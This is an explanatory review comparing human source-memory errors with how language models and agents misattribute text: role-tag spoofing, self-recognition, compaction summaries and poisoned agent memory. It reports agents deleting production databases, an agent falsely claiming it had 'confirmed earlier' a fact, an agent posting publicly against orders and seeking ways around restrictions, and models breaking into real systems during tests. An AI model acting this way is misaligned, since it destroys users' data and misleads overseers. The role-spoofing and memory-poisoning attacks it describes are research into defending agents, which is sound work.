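Source errors depend on which information people pay attention to. Loftus and colleagues report that people who were drunk when they saw an event are usually more susceptible to misinformation later. People who drink after the event and are drunk when they receive the misinformation can be more resistant, presumably because they take in less of it. The timing of sleep loss also matters. In a 2014 study by Frenda and colleagues, people who were short of sleep when they saw the event had more false memories, but a sleepless period after the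 event that ended before the misinformation did not have the same effect.

Delay makes misinformation more persuasive, because people whose memory of an event has weakened are less likely to notice that a new detail contradicts it. A complete record made early would prevent some of these errors. Having an unusually good memory may not help, since a 2013 study by Patihis and colleagues found that people who can recall the events of their own lives in exceptional detail accepted misinformation as often as anyone else.

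The table lists the remedies by the stage at which they act. Storage means the time between learning something and judging its source.

| Remedy | Stage | Effect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the source | Judgement | Removed the misinformation effect in Lindsay and Johnson's experiments | Suggestions that people had pictured while answering questions |
| Early warning | Learning | Similar to a late warning in Karanian and colleagues' study | Weakens over long delays |
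| Late warning | Judgement | Cut the loss of accuracy from 23 points to 8 | Similar sources; repeated false details in one study |
| Explaining why false details are there | Judgement | Left no significant effect in three studies | Too few studies to tell |
| Marking errors while reading | Learning | Reduced errors from stories | Some errors still got through |
| Distinctive learning | Learning, then judgement | Fewer false claims about related words | No advantage when only some lists are distinctive |
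| Original cues at the test | Judgement | Removed the misinformation effect in two studies | Little evidence after long delays |
| Early recall | Storage | No significant effect overall | Details that came from several sources |
| Undivided attention | Learning and judgement | Fewer errors than with a second task | Simpler stories did not make readers check |

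## What tells a language model who or what produced a piece of text?

People have to work out where a memory came from because the memory has no label. In principle, a language model has an easier task because its context holds the exact words it has read, along with role tags that label their source, and it can look back at both whenever it writes a new word.

Reading the tags should also be simple. Developers typically open each message with a special token, a marker that only the surrounding software can insert, and then name the role. If somebody types the same characters into a web page, the software breaks them up into ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model only has to find the latest special token and read the role after it. They proved that a network with two layers can do this.

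But training doesn't force a model to learn this rule. In ordinary conversations, users' messages sound like something a user would write and tool results look like data, so a model that ignores the tags and relies on style will identify the source correctly nearly every time. Its mistake will only show when the style and the tag conflict.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues looked inside models to see whether they follow the tags or the style of the text. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, in this case the token's role. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data because the text inside reasoning tags nearly always sounds like reasoning, so a probe that learned to identify it might be responding to the tags or to the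 style.

To separate the two, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five tags (system, user, chain of thought, final answer and tool). Because the words were the same under all five, the probe could learn only what the tags did to the hidden states. The researchers also added filler text so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role.

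They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes. The conversation was between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download and study. They ran it with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to each kind of text's original role.

| Tags | Model's reasoning | User's messages | Model's answers |
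|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| User tags around everything | 85% | 82% | 92% |

When all the text was wrapped in user tags, the probe assigned only a 2% probability to the reasoning being the user's. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, so its response to untagged reasoning suggests that text that sounds like reasoning changes the hidden state much as a reasoning tag does.

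The result held in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When Ye and colleagues put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, the probes still assigned them a 76–88% chance of being the user's and less than a 20% chance of being a tool's. The probes assigned the models' own answers in tool tags an 85–98% chance of being the model's. This creates a security risk because text from an untrusted source can gain the authority of a trusted one by sounding like it.

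The probe was also less likely to class a token as system text the further the token was from the start of the context, and inserting extra system tags made no difference.

The percentages are probably less solid than the general finding. They describe how a classifier trained on single messages of web text behaves on conversations, not how strongly a model "believes" something. Edelman and colleagues trained more than 100 such probes on each of two other models, and even the best were worse at detecting misattributed text than probes trained on whole conversations made of random tokens. The team calls the original design an inconsistent tool.

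### Asking models who said what

Edelman and colleagues also tested models by putting a conversation into the context, picking a few words that occurred only once, and asking whether the message containing those words was a tool result. In one version, they pasted several consecutive messages from different roles into a single message, so that the content suggested the wrong source. In another, they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue to the role, and added formatting that imitated the start of a new message.

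Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation formatting did, while GPT-5.4 was more often wrong about misleading content. The claim by Ye and colleagues that style outweighs other cues is therefore too general. The exact rates also depended on the wording of the question.

Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, answered correctly 100% of the time on ordinary conversations and 0% of the time on both misleading versions. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was consistently following the wrong cue. After the researchers trained it on examples with misleading content, it got every new example of that kind right, but it still scored 0% when the imitation formatting matched its own message format.

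They found a possible reason in a tiny network they trained from scratch. After training on ordinary conversations, the network inferred a message's role from nearby words in the message. After further training with misleading content, it relied instead on the nearest role name that seemed to open a message, whether or not the marker before that name was genuine. Each shortcut had worked perfectly on the data the network had been trained on by then.

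Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found similar variation in how 14 open-weight models handled conflicting instructions. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, but gpt-oss mostly followed the policy when taking an action. This is weaker evidence about how models identify sources, because a model could recognize where an instruction came from and still follow a later one.

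### Text that sounds like nobody in particular

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the role label by removing stylistic cues. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions with no "I", no "you" and no instructions. They placed each one in a message labelled as coming from the assistant (the model's own role), the user or the system, and compared the model's hidden states.

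In 13 of 25 open-weight models, putting the text in the assistant role changed the model's internal state more than switching it between user and system did. When asked "Who wrote the message before this question?", seven models answered "you" clearly more often if the text was in the assistant role. Qwen3.8-27B did so with a probability of 77%, compared with at most 7% for the other roles. All seven were among the 13 models with the larger internal change, which would happen by chance about once in 250 times.

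The researchers then tested whether the models use this mark. In six of the seven models, they replaced the part of the hidden state that carries it with the values from the user version of the same text. Those models then claimed the message as their own at most 7% of the time. They still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edit hadn't simply damaged them.

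However, the label a model uses may not be the role name. Qwen3.8-27B's message format adds an empty reasoning block to the model's own messages. When Li and colleagues left the block out, the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. When they let the model reason before answering, it still identified 63% of its messages as its own.

gpt-oss-20b took part in both studies. It claimed 77% of the neutral messages in its own role, yet tags barely affected how the probe classed its stylised text. That pattern fits a judge who combines clues: the tag counts when the words sound like nobody in particular, and style takes over when they don't. The comparison is only suggestive, because one figure comes from the model's answers and the other from its hidden states.

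The tendency to use the label seems to come from training, because Qwen3.5-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but lacks the mark. Li and colleagues suspect that agent training produces the mark, though they haven't compared models before and after such training. They also didn't test tool messages, which matter most to an agent.

### A memory experiment for models

Ranjan and colleagues gave models a task similar to Garrison and colleagues' word-pair experiment on people. In half the trials, the model copied the second word of a complete pair, and in the other half it supplied the second word itself. It then labeled the second word as external (given to it) or internal (its own) and rated its confidence. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models.

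The first experiment had two conditions. In the single-turn condition, the model did all the steps in one reply. In the chained condition, it did each step in a separate turn, with the earlier turns still in its context.

Every model correctly identified all of its own words, but the models tended to answer "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would also score 100% on them. For words that the researchers had supplied, accuracy ranged from 48% to 100%.

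The strongest predictor of a source error was misreading, in which the model wrote a different word from the one it had received. Gemma 3 12B did this in 63% of its single-turn trials with supplied words. If it then said the word was its own, it was arguably right. With misreadings excluded, estimated accuracy was 91% for this model and 95% or more for the four others with reliable estimates.

These estimates come from a regression, and the 91% doesn't show how much the conditions differed. When Gemma 3 12B had copied the word correctly, it got the source right in all 53 single-turn trials but in only 53.5% of 129 chained trials, or about 67% overall. For this model, spreading the task over several turns reduced misreading but made the source judgement itself less accurate.

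In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Average accuracy fell to 66% for supplied words and 48% for the models' own. Misreading can't explain this drop, because when the researchers excluded it, accuracy for supplied words was still only 79% without feedback and 53% when they told the model whether each answer was right.

The higher score for supplied words mostly reflects a bias toward guessing "external". Without feedback, the models were right about 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own, because they answered "external" for the other 62%. Most models could barely tell supplied words from their own, although Llama 3.3 70B did much better. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 sessions.

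Feedback removed the average difference between the two kinds of word, but not all the models had learned to judge sources. Gemma 3 12B began to give systematically reversed answers. Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate in the shorter sessions, but its confidence now tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Two features of the design may have made the second experiment harder than it looks. The model copied each supplied word into its own message, so these words appeared under the same role tag as the words it generated. To answer correctly, it had to check whether the user had given the word first. The researchers also left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the earliest pairs may have dropped out of the context in long sessions.

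### How both findings can be right

Ye and colleagues conclude that models judge sources by style and mostly ignore the tag, while several of the models in Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment judged sources almost perfectly. These results are compatible because the tasks differed. Ranjan and colleagues' experiment used single common words, which have no style that could mislead a model, and the answer appeared only a few lines earlier. Ye and colleagues used whole passages with a distinctive style that conflicted with the tag, and they measured hidden states without asking the model anything. The two studies also had no models in common.

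Qwen3.5-27B answered the same kind of question with 100% accuracy when the clues agreed and 0% when they conflicted. A high score on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the label. The second word-pair experiment showed that models can also fail without any misleading style, when they have to find the right exchange among many similar ones.

### Do models recognise their own writing?

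If models infer sources from style, they should be able to recognise their own text without a label, at least when it differs enough from the alternatives. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixed results from earlier work. One group found that models had some ability to do this, while another found that they picked whichever answer seemed best. Chat training appears to matter, since *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a study in which the chat version of a small Llama model recognised its own text and the version without chat training did poorly.

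In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries. The probability that the model claimed a summary as its own was 85–88% for summaries it had written and near zero for those by humans. But it was about as likely to claim summaries written by the version of itself without chat training. It seems to have been judging whether it could have written the text.

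Identifying a text's author becomes much harder when all the candidates are language models. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written each of a set of texts produced by the same ten models. Always answering "not mine" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on short texts and 72% on longer ones. When they had to name the author from a list, they did about as well as chance. They named a GPT or Claude model for 94% of the short texts and 98% of the longer ones, although those families had written only 40%. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with these families. This resembles a reader who forgets which newspaper a claim appeared in and picks the most likely one.

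Models also differ in their criterion for disowning a text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' earlier replies, such as an argument for blockbuster games from a model that consistently preferred indie games. They then asked the models whether any of the replies had come from somebody else. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9–35% of the insertions that went against its preferences and never disowned a reply of its own, which suggests a strict criterion.

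With the question that worked best, the model detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. A better question also helps people, as Lindsay and Johnson found with misleading texts. Without the false-alarm rate for the same question, though, the 95% doesn't show whether the model got better at telling inserted text from its own or just became more likely to label any text as not its own.

Some of the clues models used had little to do with authorship. In records of agents fixing software, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to identify successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in another model's messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially.

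G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found evidence of a less superficial process. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer with "Haggis is". The model could then report that somebody else had supplied the opening. When the researchers replaced its stored internal record of the question with the record of a question about haggis, it stopped reporting this, although the answer hadn't changed. They got the same result with four other topics. The model was apparently comparing the text with what it had been about to say. This is perhaps the closest parallel to the traces of mental work that people use to recognise their own ideas.

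The same study found that models predict the next word with more certainty when reading their own text than when reading another model's, even if nobody asks them who wrote it. In OLMo 3, whose developers released copies from several stages of training, this effect at first appeared only when the text was inside the model's own role tag. After further training, it also appeared when the model's text was under another tag or none. So a label can be important early in training and become less necessary as the model learns to recognise its own style. G. and Lindsey didn't test contexts in which a model's own words alternate with tool results and files, as they do when a model works as an agent.

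### Where the comparison with memory breaks down

The words in a model's context stay exact until the software cuts or summarises them, so a model that fails after ten word pairs has probably failed to find or use the evidence, whereas a person might have forgotten it. Unlike a witness, who can't see the accident again, an agent can also reread a file.

Models reading text have no counterpart to the colours and sounds that make a memory of a real event vivid. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that supplied words were easier to identify after a delay because they had richer perceptual and contextual features, as the source-monitoring framework predicts for people. The models' tendency to answer "external" is a simpler explanation.

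People tend to attribute a related word to an outside source because it comes to mind easily. In models, however, closer relatedness slightly reduced misreading and had almost no effect on source accuracy.

Asking people where information came from can prompt them to check more carefully. Edelman and colleagues asked two models about the source of parts of tool results they had mistaken for a user's words. The models gave the wrong source for exactly those parts, so the question revealed the original mistake but didn't correct it.

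These experiments all concern who or what produced a text, and none tests whether models can tell a live system from reference material. An agent might well judge whether a database is live by its appearance, just as models judge a speaker by style, but that is an extrapolation from this evidence.

Memory terms may not be needed to explain models' source errors. Edelman and colleagues explain these errors as an ordinary failure to generalise. Several rules fit the training data, the model learned a wrong one, and it fails on inputs that the data didn't cover. This explains why training Qwen3.5-27B against one misleading clue left it vulnerable to another, which a theory of human memory wouldn't predict. The psychologists' methods are still useful, because separating discrimination from guessing bias showed how poorly most models did in the second word-pair experiment.

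Another objection is that a model that recognises "its own" text is recognising one character's style. G. and Lindsey describe the view behind this objection, that language models are simulators which can produce any character and have no special tie to the assistant they usually play. They think later training creates a closer tie, and they offer the model's greater certainty about its own text as evidence.

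Researchers disagree about what counts as a model's own text. Li and colleagues include any message under the assistant's tag, even one a researcher wrote, because the context is an agent's only record of what it did. Wang and colleagues think the model should disown a message that someone else put under that tag. A model that always relied on the tag would therefore pass Li and colleagues' test but fail the one Wang and colleagues use.

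## How do summaries, stored notes and examples come to be treated as fact?

An agent on a long task often works from its own notes instead of the original files. Those notes are reference material, because they describe how things looked when the agent wrote them, and some may have been guesses from the start. An agent that acts on such a note as if it were a checked, current fact is confusing reference material with the live system.

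Agents tend to produce these notes automatically during long tasks. When the context is nearly full, the software typically prompts the model to write a summary, deletes most of the history and has the model continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example is thinking of moving its live database from `db1` to `db2`. The agent reads about the plan in the developer's note.

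| Stage | Text in the agent's context | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| File | "We may switch the shop to db2 on Monday" | Nothing |
| Reasoning | "The shop is probably on db2 by now" | The developer, and the chance that the switch never happened |
| Summary | "The shop's live database is db2" | The word "probably", and the file's text |
| Action | "I confirmed earlier that db2 is live", then a delete command | Any sign that nobody checked |

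The agent starts to lose track of the source while reasoning, when it restates the developer's plan as its own guess. At that stage it can still look back at the note. Compaction then deletes the note's text and leaves a sentence that mentions neither the source nor any uncertainty. The agent could open the file again, but it has little reason to if the summary presents the matter as settled.

### Guesses that become rules

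*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often summaries misstate rules about what an agent may do. Small open-weight models worked on invented office tasks, and a ledger recorded which actions needed approval. On fresh tasks, 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that the ledger contradicted. False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

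Many of the restrictions began as guesses. In an earlier set of tasks, Chu traced 46 of 64 false restrictions to the model's reasoning, where it had written things like "Before publishing, I might need approval". The prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval", and most of the false restrictions disappeared when Chu replaced that sentence with a more precise one.

False permissions are more worrying. In one task, somebody approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary included only the approval and a condition on it. The model that continued from this summary renamed the folder in two of four runs, but never did so when Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler. Over two sets of replays, the filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and models that kept the full history took no unauthorised actions.

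But Chu combined those two sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which could be chance. For false restrictions, the planned test found no significant effect on what the model did next. OpenAI has apparently seen the problem in training. Chu cites a company report of a model that followed restrictions its predecessor had invented in a summary.

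### Claims that lose their doubt

A summary can also keep a claim but drop the warning that came with it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested this with claims of authorisation that only the requester had made and nobody had verified. Five summarisers dropped the warning 10–13% of the time, and five small models that compress an agent's memory dropped it 36–90% of the time.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) examined how this affects later decisions. An agent had to grant or refuse access requests, and its only evidence was a note about a user called Alice. Alice was a "viewer" with few rights, but every version of the note suggested that she was an administrator.

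| Wording of the note | Requests wrongly granted, across five models |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim, with "a user states" | 47–81% |
| The same claim, with a forged "system of record" as its source | 81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

Expressing doubt about a claim in the note made far more difference than naming its source. When the note attributed the claim to a user, only Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more cautious, and the other four models still granted at least 79% of the requests. Some expressions of doubt had little effect. For example, most of the models acted on a claim marked "reportedly" as they would on a plain statement.

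A model can lose facts to compaction without giving false answers. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length, and asked about 20 of them. Claude got 40% right, reported that the other 60% were gone, and gave no wrong answers. It could probably detect those gaps because the facts had vanished completely, whereas a claim that survives without its source leaves no gap to detect.

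Writing a note can even force the writer to guess. *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (2026) uses messages from senders with names such as Taylor Lin, which don't reveal a gender. Someone writing a note about such a sender in a language with gendered word forms may have to pick a gender, and once the message is gone, a later reader can't tell that the choice was a guess.

### "I confirmed earlier"

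*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) gives the clearest example of an agent mistaking a summary's claim for its own finding. It examines one session of a coding agent that used Qwen3.8-27B and ran in Pi, an open-source program for such agents. Text copied from Pi with the mouse contained stray line breaks and spaces, and the user wanted an extension to fix this. The agent reasoned that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function, and it decided to build one. Before it wrote any code, compaction replaced earlier parts of the session with a summary. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that intercepting the copy was impossible.

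Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before the compaction and restarted it from that point many times, a technique known as resampling. They varied only the compaction method and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan.

| Method | What the agent has afterwards | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | The full history | 15 of 15 |
| transparent-compact-pi | Everything the agent and user had openly said, word for word, with a list of what is missing and a tool for searching the full record | 24 of 35 |
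| Pi's default | A summary by the model, which did not see its earlier reasoning | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | A shortened record, with detail only for the latest stretch, and a search tool that does not reach the reasoning | 12 of 35 |

With Pi's default method, the model had to summarise the session without seeing the reasoning that contained the decision. In 26 of the 35 runs, it stated without qualification that an extension could not intercept the copy. One agent then noted, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API", and gave up on the idea, although it had not confirmed this. Another agent said it remembered the claim from the summary but still treated the claim as established.

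Most of these agents knew that they were working from a second-hand account. In 31 of the 35 runs, they mentioned the compaction or referred to their earlier work as something reported to them. Twelve agents doubted a claim and checked it, but nearly always one about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. Knowing that the whole record was second-hand didn't lead them to ask where each claim in it came from. People in misinformation experiments can likewise know that they read a text about an event and still remember seeing a detail that they only read.

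In transparent-compact-pi, the agent receives a message with the instruction to "distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence", and the search tool labels each finding with its source. In six runs, agents used the tool to look up earlier decisions and found their original plan, which five of them carried out. The experiment doesn't show how much the labels contributed. When Woolford and Suzuki removed nearly all of the method's guidance to the agent, 20 of 35 runs still kept the plan, a drop that chance could explain.

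All the runs started from the same moment in the same session. Thirty-five runs per method are enough to show that the method mattered at that moment, because a gap as large as 24 to 13 would rarely arise by chance. But even many more runs from that moment wouldn't show how often similar moments occur in other sessions. The gap was larger with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, though its runs continued the same session. None of its 20 runs kept the plan with Pi's default, compared with 14 of 20 with a version of transparent-compact-pi that couldn't recover reasoning. Woolford also designed the winning method, although the researchers had registered their tests in advance and the AI scorers didn't know which method each run had used.

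The evidence about source confusion is weaker than these figures. It comes from an exploratory, AI-assisted reading of the runs, and the paper quotes only four clear cases. With Qwen, there was no clear link between a summary's claim about the copy function and whether the agent kept its plan. Several agents overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen steps. So agents sometimes mistake a summary's claim for their own finding, but the study doesn't show that this made them abandon the plan.

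### Notes that outlast the session

A summary normally affects only the task in progress, but some agents also keep notes for later conversations. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, stores them in files such as `MEMORY.md`. It also has a "heartbeat", which regularly wakes the agent to check email, news feeds and other sources. In the January 2026 version, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation, so anything the agent read in the background entered the context it used to answer the user. The user might never see that material.

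Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, studied how false information that an agent encounters enters its memory and then affects its behaviour. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted misleading posts on it. Some posts recommended software versions with known security holes, some promoted fictional financial services with hidden flaws, and others cited academic papers that don't exist. The posts contained no instructions to the agent, so this was not prompt injection.

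Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during a heartbeat. After some ordinary conversation, the user asked them to save notes. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agents a task to which the post was relevant, such as choosing a software version. In a more realistic test, the misleading post was one of 20 in a feed. The table shows the results without web search.

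| The user's request | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Save what you learned today | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Review the whole session and save useful findings to `MEMORY.md` | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

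The 91% and 76% figures come from a bad case, in which the agent went straight to the misleading post and the user later asked for a thorough review. A casual request after browsing a mixed feed misled the agents 4% of the time, which is probably two runs out of 45. Web search cut the 76% to 42%. The study used one small model, and the same model judged from each answer whether the agent had been misled.

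Zhang and colleagues explain the results partly as a failure of source monitoring. A saved note may not record where a claim came from, so in a later session the agent can treat a stranger's post as its own knowledge. They also cite the sleeper effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s. People may at first discount a claim from a poor source, but they can forget the source sooner than the claim, and the claim continues to influence them.

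One comparison in the results looks like a sleeper effect. When the agents got the task immediately after reading the post, they were misled 47% of the time, averaged over the five personalities. After a thorough save and a new session, the rate was 76%. But the request to save "useful findings" may have encouraged the agent to write the post up as advice, and with web search the rate did not rise (44% and 42%). A moderator had also written the posts, and every comment agreed with them, so the agents had little reason to distrust them at first, as a sleeper effect requires. A proper test would start with a source that the agent distrusts and compare saved notes that name the source with notes that don't.

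Losing the source can only do this kind of damage if the agent would have used it. Most of the models in Kwon's study hardly used sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, and all five of Zhang and colleagues' agents ran on it, so missing sources may have mattered more in their study than they would with other models.

An agent can also lose track of a source the moment the software writes a note, whereas a person's memory of a source fades gradually. Kwon tested two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, by planting tentative remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted". Both products turned every remark into a firm statement that Alice was an administrator, while a simple store that kept the original wording never did.

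Stored notes can mislead an agent even without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost her rights. When the conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated their notes, and the agent granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the agent granted 69% of requests with mem0's notes and 75% with LangMem's. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) argues more generally that a memory can mislead an agent even when every record in it is accurate, because the reasons for a past verdict may no longer hold.

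### Inferences that pass for evidence

An agent can also mistake its own inference for something it has read, even when all the evidence is still available to it. In people, this is a failure of reality monitoring, as when someone remembers seeing books in an office that had none.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to cause such errors. They took 1,090 rumours about six news events from Twitter. For each rumour, GPT-4.1-mini selected true reports and arranged them into a feed of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. Agents based on 14 models read the feeds, wrote an account of what had happened, and then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

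One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed him at the scene early on and later reported his death. None of them gave the order of the deaths, but an agent concluded with 92% confidence that he had died first.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. When five agents voted, the majority still accepted 60–75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate AI judge that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 58–70%. All five agents had read the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence.

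This counts as a reality-monitoring error because the agent linked the posts itself but reported that the feed, an outside source, had established the link. Garrison and colleagues' participants made the same kind of mistake when they mistook words they had supplied themselves for words they had perceived.

However, the agents could still read the posts, so they may not have lost track of anything and may just have had a low standard for what counts as support. They had to choose between true and false, and their decisions became 6–29 percentage points more accurate when the researchers added an "uncertain" option and a warning about feeds with no direct support. But a general tendency to say yes can't fully explain the results, because acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours was 77% with the full method and only 27% when a single prompt produced the posts. Asking the agents which post stated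 the link would be a more direct test.

Accepting a rumour may also have been a fair reading of the material in some cases. One rumour was that the gunman in a 2014 shooting in Ottawa had converted to Islam, and the draft behind the feed mentioned reports of a conversion. The rates shouldn't be applied to the strongest current agents, because most of the models were older or small, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters.

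### Sample values and worked examples

Documentation contains many sample values that look real, such as customer numbers, dates and server names. An agent might copy one into a live command, as the shop's agent did with `db.example.com`. There is little published evidence that this happens, and nobody seems to have measured how often.

Warnings in some prompts are indirect signs of the problem. *GOAT* (2025), which presents a way of training agents to use tools, includes a prompt that forbids the model, partly in capital letters, from filling in a command with default or other values from the documentation. The developers had probably seen a model do this, or at least expected it. A test prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) similarly restricts models to evidence from the request or earlier results and forbids them from inventing identifiers, paths or dates.

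Researchers have measured a related error, in which the agent makes up a value. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that looked up quality problems at a factory's bonding station. It searched for `BOND-1`, a station that didn't exist, and took the empty result to mean that there had been no failures, so it reported that quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. Copying a sample station number from a manual could cause the same kind of unnoticed error, but these figures don't show that this happens.

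Checks for made-up values may miss values copied from reference material. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, counts a value as fabricated only if it can't be traced to any source, and it accepts earlier tool results as a source. If an agent opened a help page with a tool and then used a sample number from it as real data, the number might therefore pass.

Agents can also follow instructions in documentation instead of the user's. OpenAI describes an agent that was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. Under the contest's instructions, participants submit results on GitHub, and the agent opened a public submission there. It may have mistaken general instructions for contestants for its own orders. But the same model often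 looked for ways around its restrictions, so it could equally have understood the difference and ignored its orders.

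## What happened when agents acted on the wrong system?

During 2026, agents deleted two production databases, broke into computers unrelated to their tasks, and sent the police a made-up tip about a killing. In several cases the agent treated a live system as practice material. In others it recognised that the system was real but misjudged what it was allowed to do there. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had full transcripts of what its models wrote and did. The accounts of the deleted databases come mostly from their owners.

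### Two deleted databases

Alexey Grigorev built DataTalks.Club, a community that offers courses in data engineering. On February 26, 2026, he was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He describes the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, posted under the name alexeyondata. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks. Terraform lists everything it manages in a "state file" and treats anything missing from the list as not yet built.

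Grigorev had put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the live course site. Claude had advised him to keep them apart, but sharing saved perhaps $5–10 a month. The deletion then happened in five steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform began to build systems that already existed. He stopped it partway, which left some duplicates.
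2. He asked the agent to work out which resources were duplicates and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones.
4. The agent put the old state file in place of the current one, and Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's `destroy` command, because Terraform had created the resources. The command deletes everything in the state file.

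The course site's database, servers and network disappeared, and so did the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake "confused the automation about what was 'real'". This describes the first step well, but the automation was Terraform, which isn't a language model. The agent made its own mistake later, when it put the old state file to live use although Grigorev had supplied it as reference material. The agent justified the `destroy` command by where the resources came from. It was right about their origin, but the live systems and the duplicates shared that origin, so the agent couldn't use it to tell which resources were safe to delete.

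Grigorev's account doesn't include the agent's reasoning when it swapped the files. It may have lost track of which file described which systems, or it may never have considered that the swap would change what the command deleted. Grigorev blames himself for letting an agent run such commands at all, and he also takes responsibility in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

In April 2026, an AI agent working in the staging environment of a company called PocketOS deleted the company's production database and all the backups of its storage volumes. The founder, who posts as lifeof_jer, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted everything in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting provider, Railway. When asked to explain itself, the agent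 listed the safety rules it had broken, which the founder calls a confession.

The provider's records could confirm the deletion but wouldn't show why the agent requested it, and the agent's confession is weak evidence of the reason. When a model explains an earlier action, it writes new text that may not describe what led to the action. In its own investigations, Anthropic found that models gave different answers when it phrased its questions differently. An agent that mistook production for staging could also have broken the same rules as one that never considered the difference. A status error is most likely, because the agent was working in staging, but the confession can't rule out a scope error.

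### Four security exercises that reached the internet

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, and a fourth on September 9. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports. None of the prompts said which systems were in scope.

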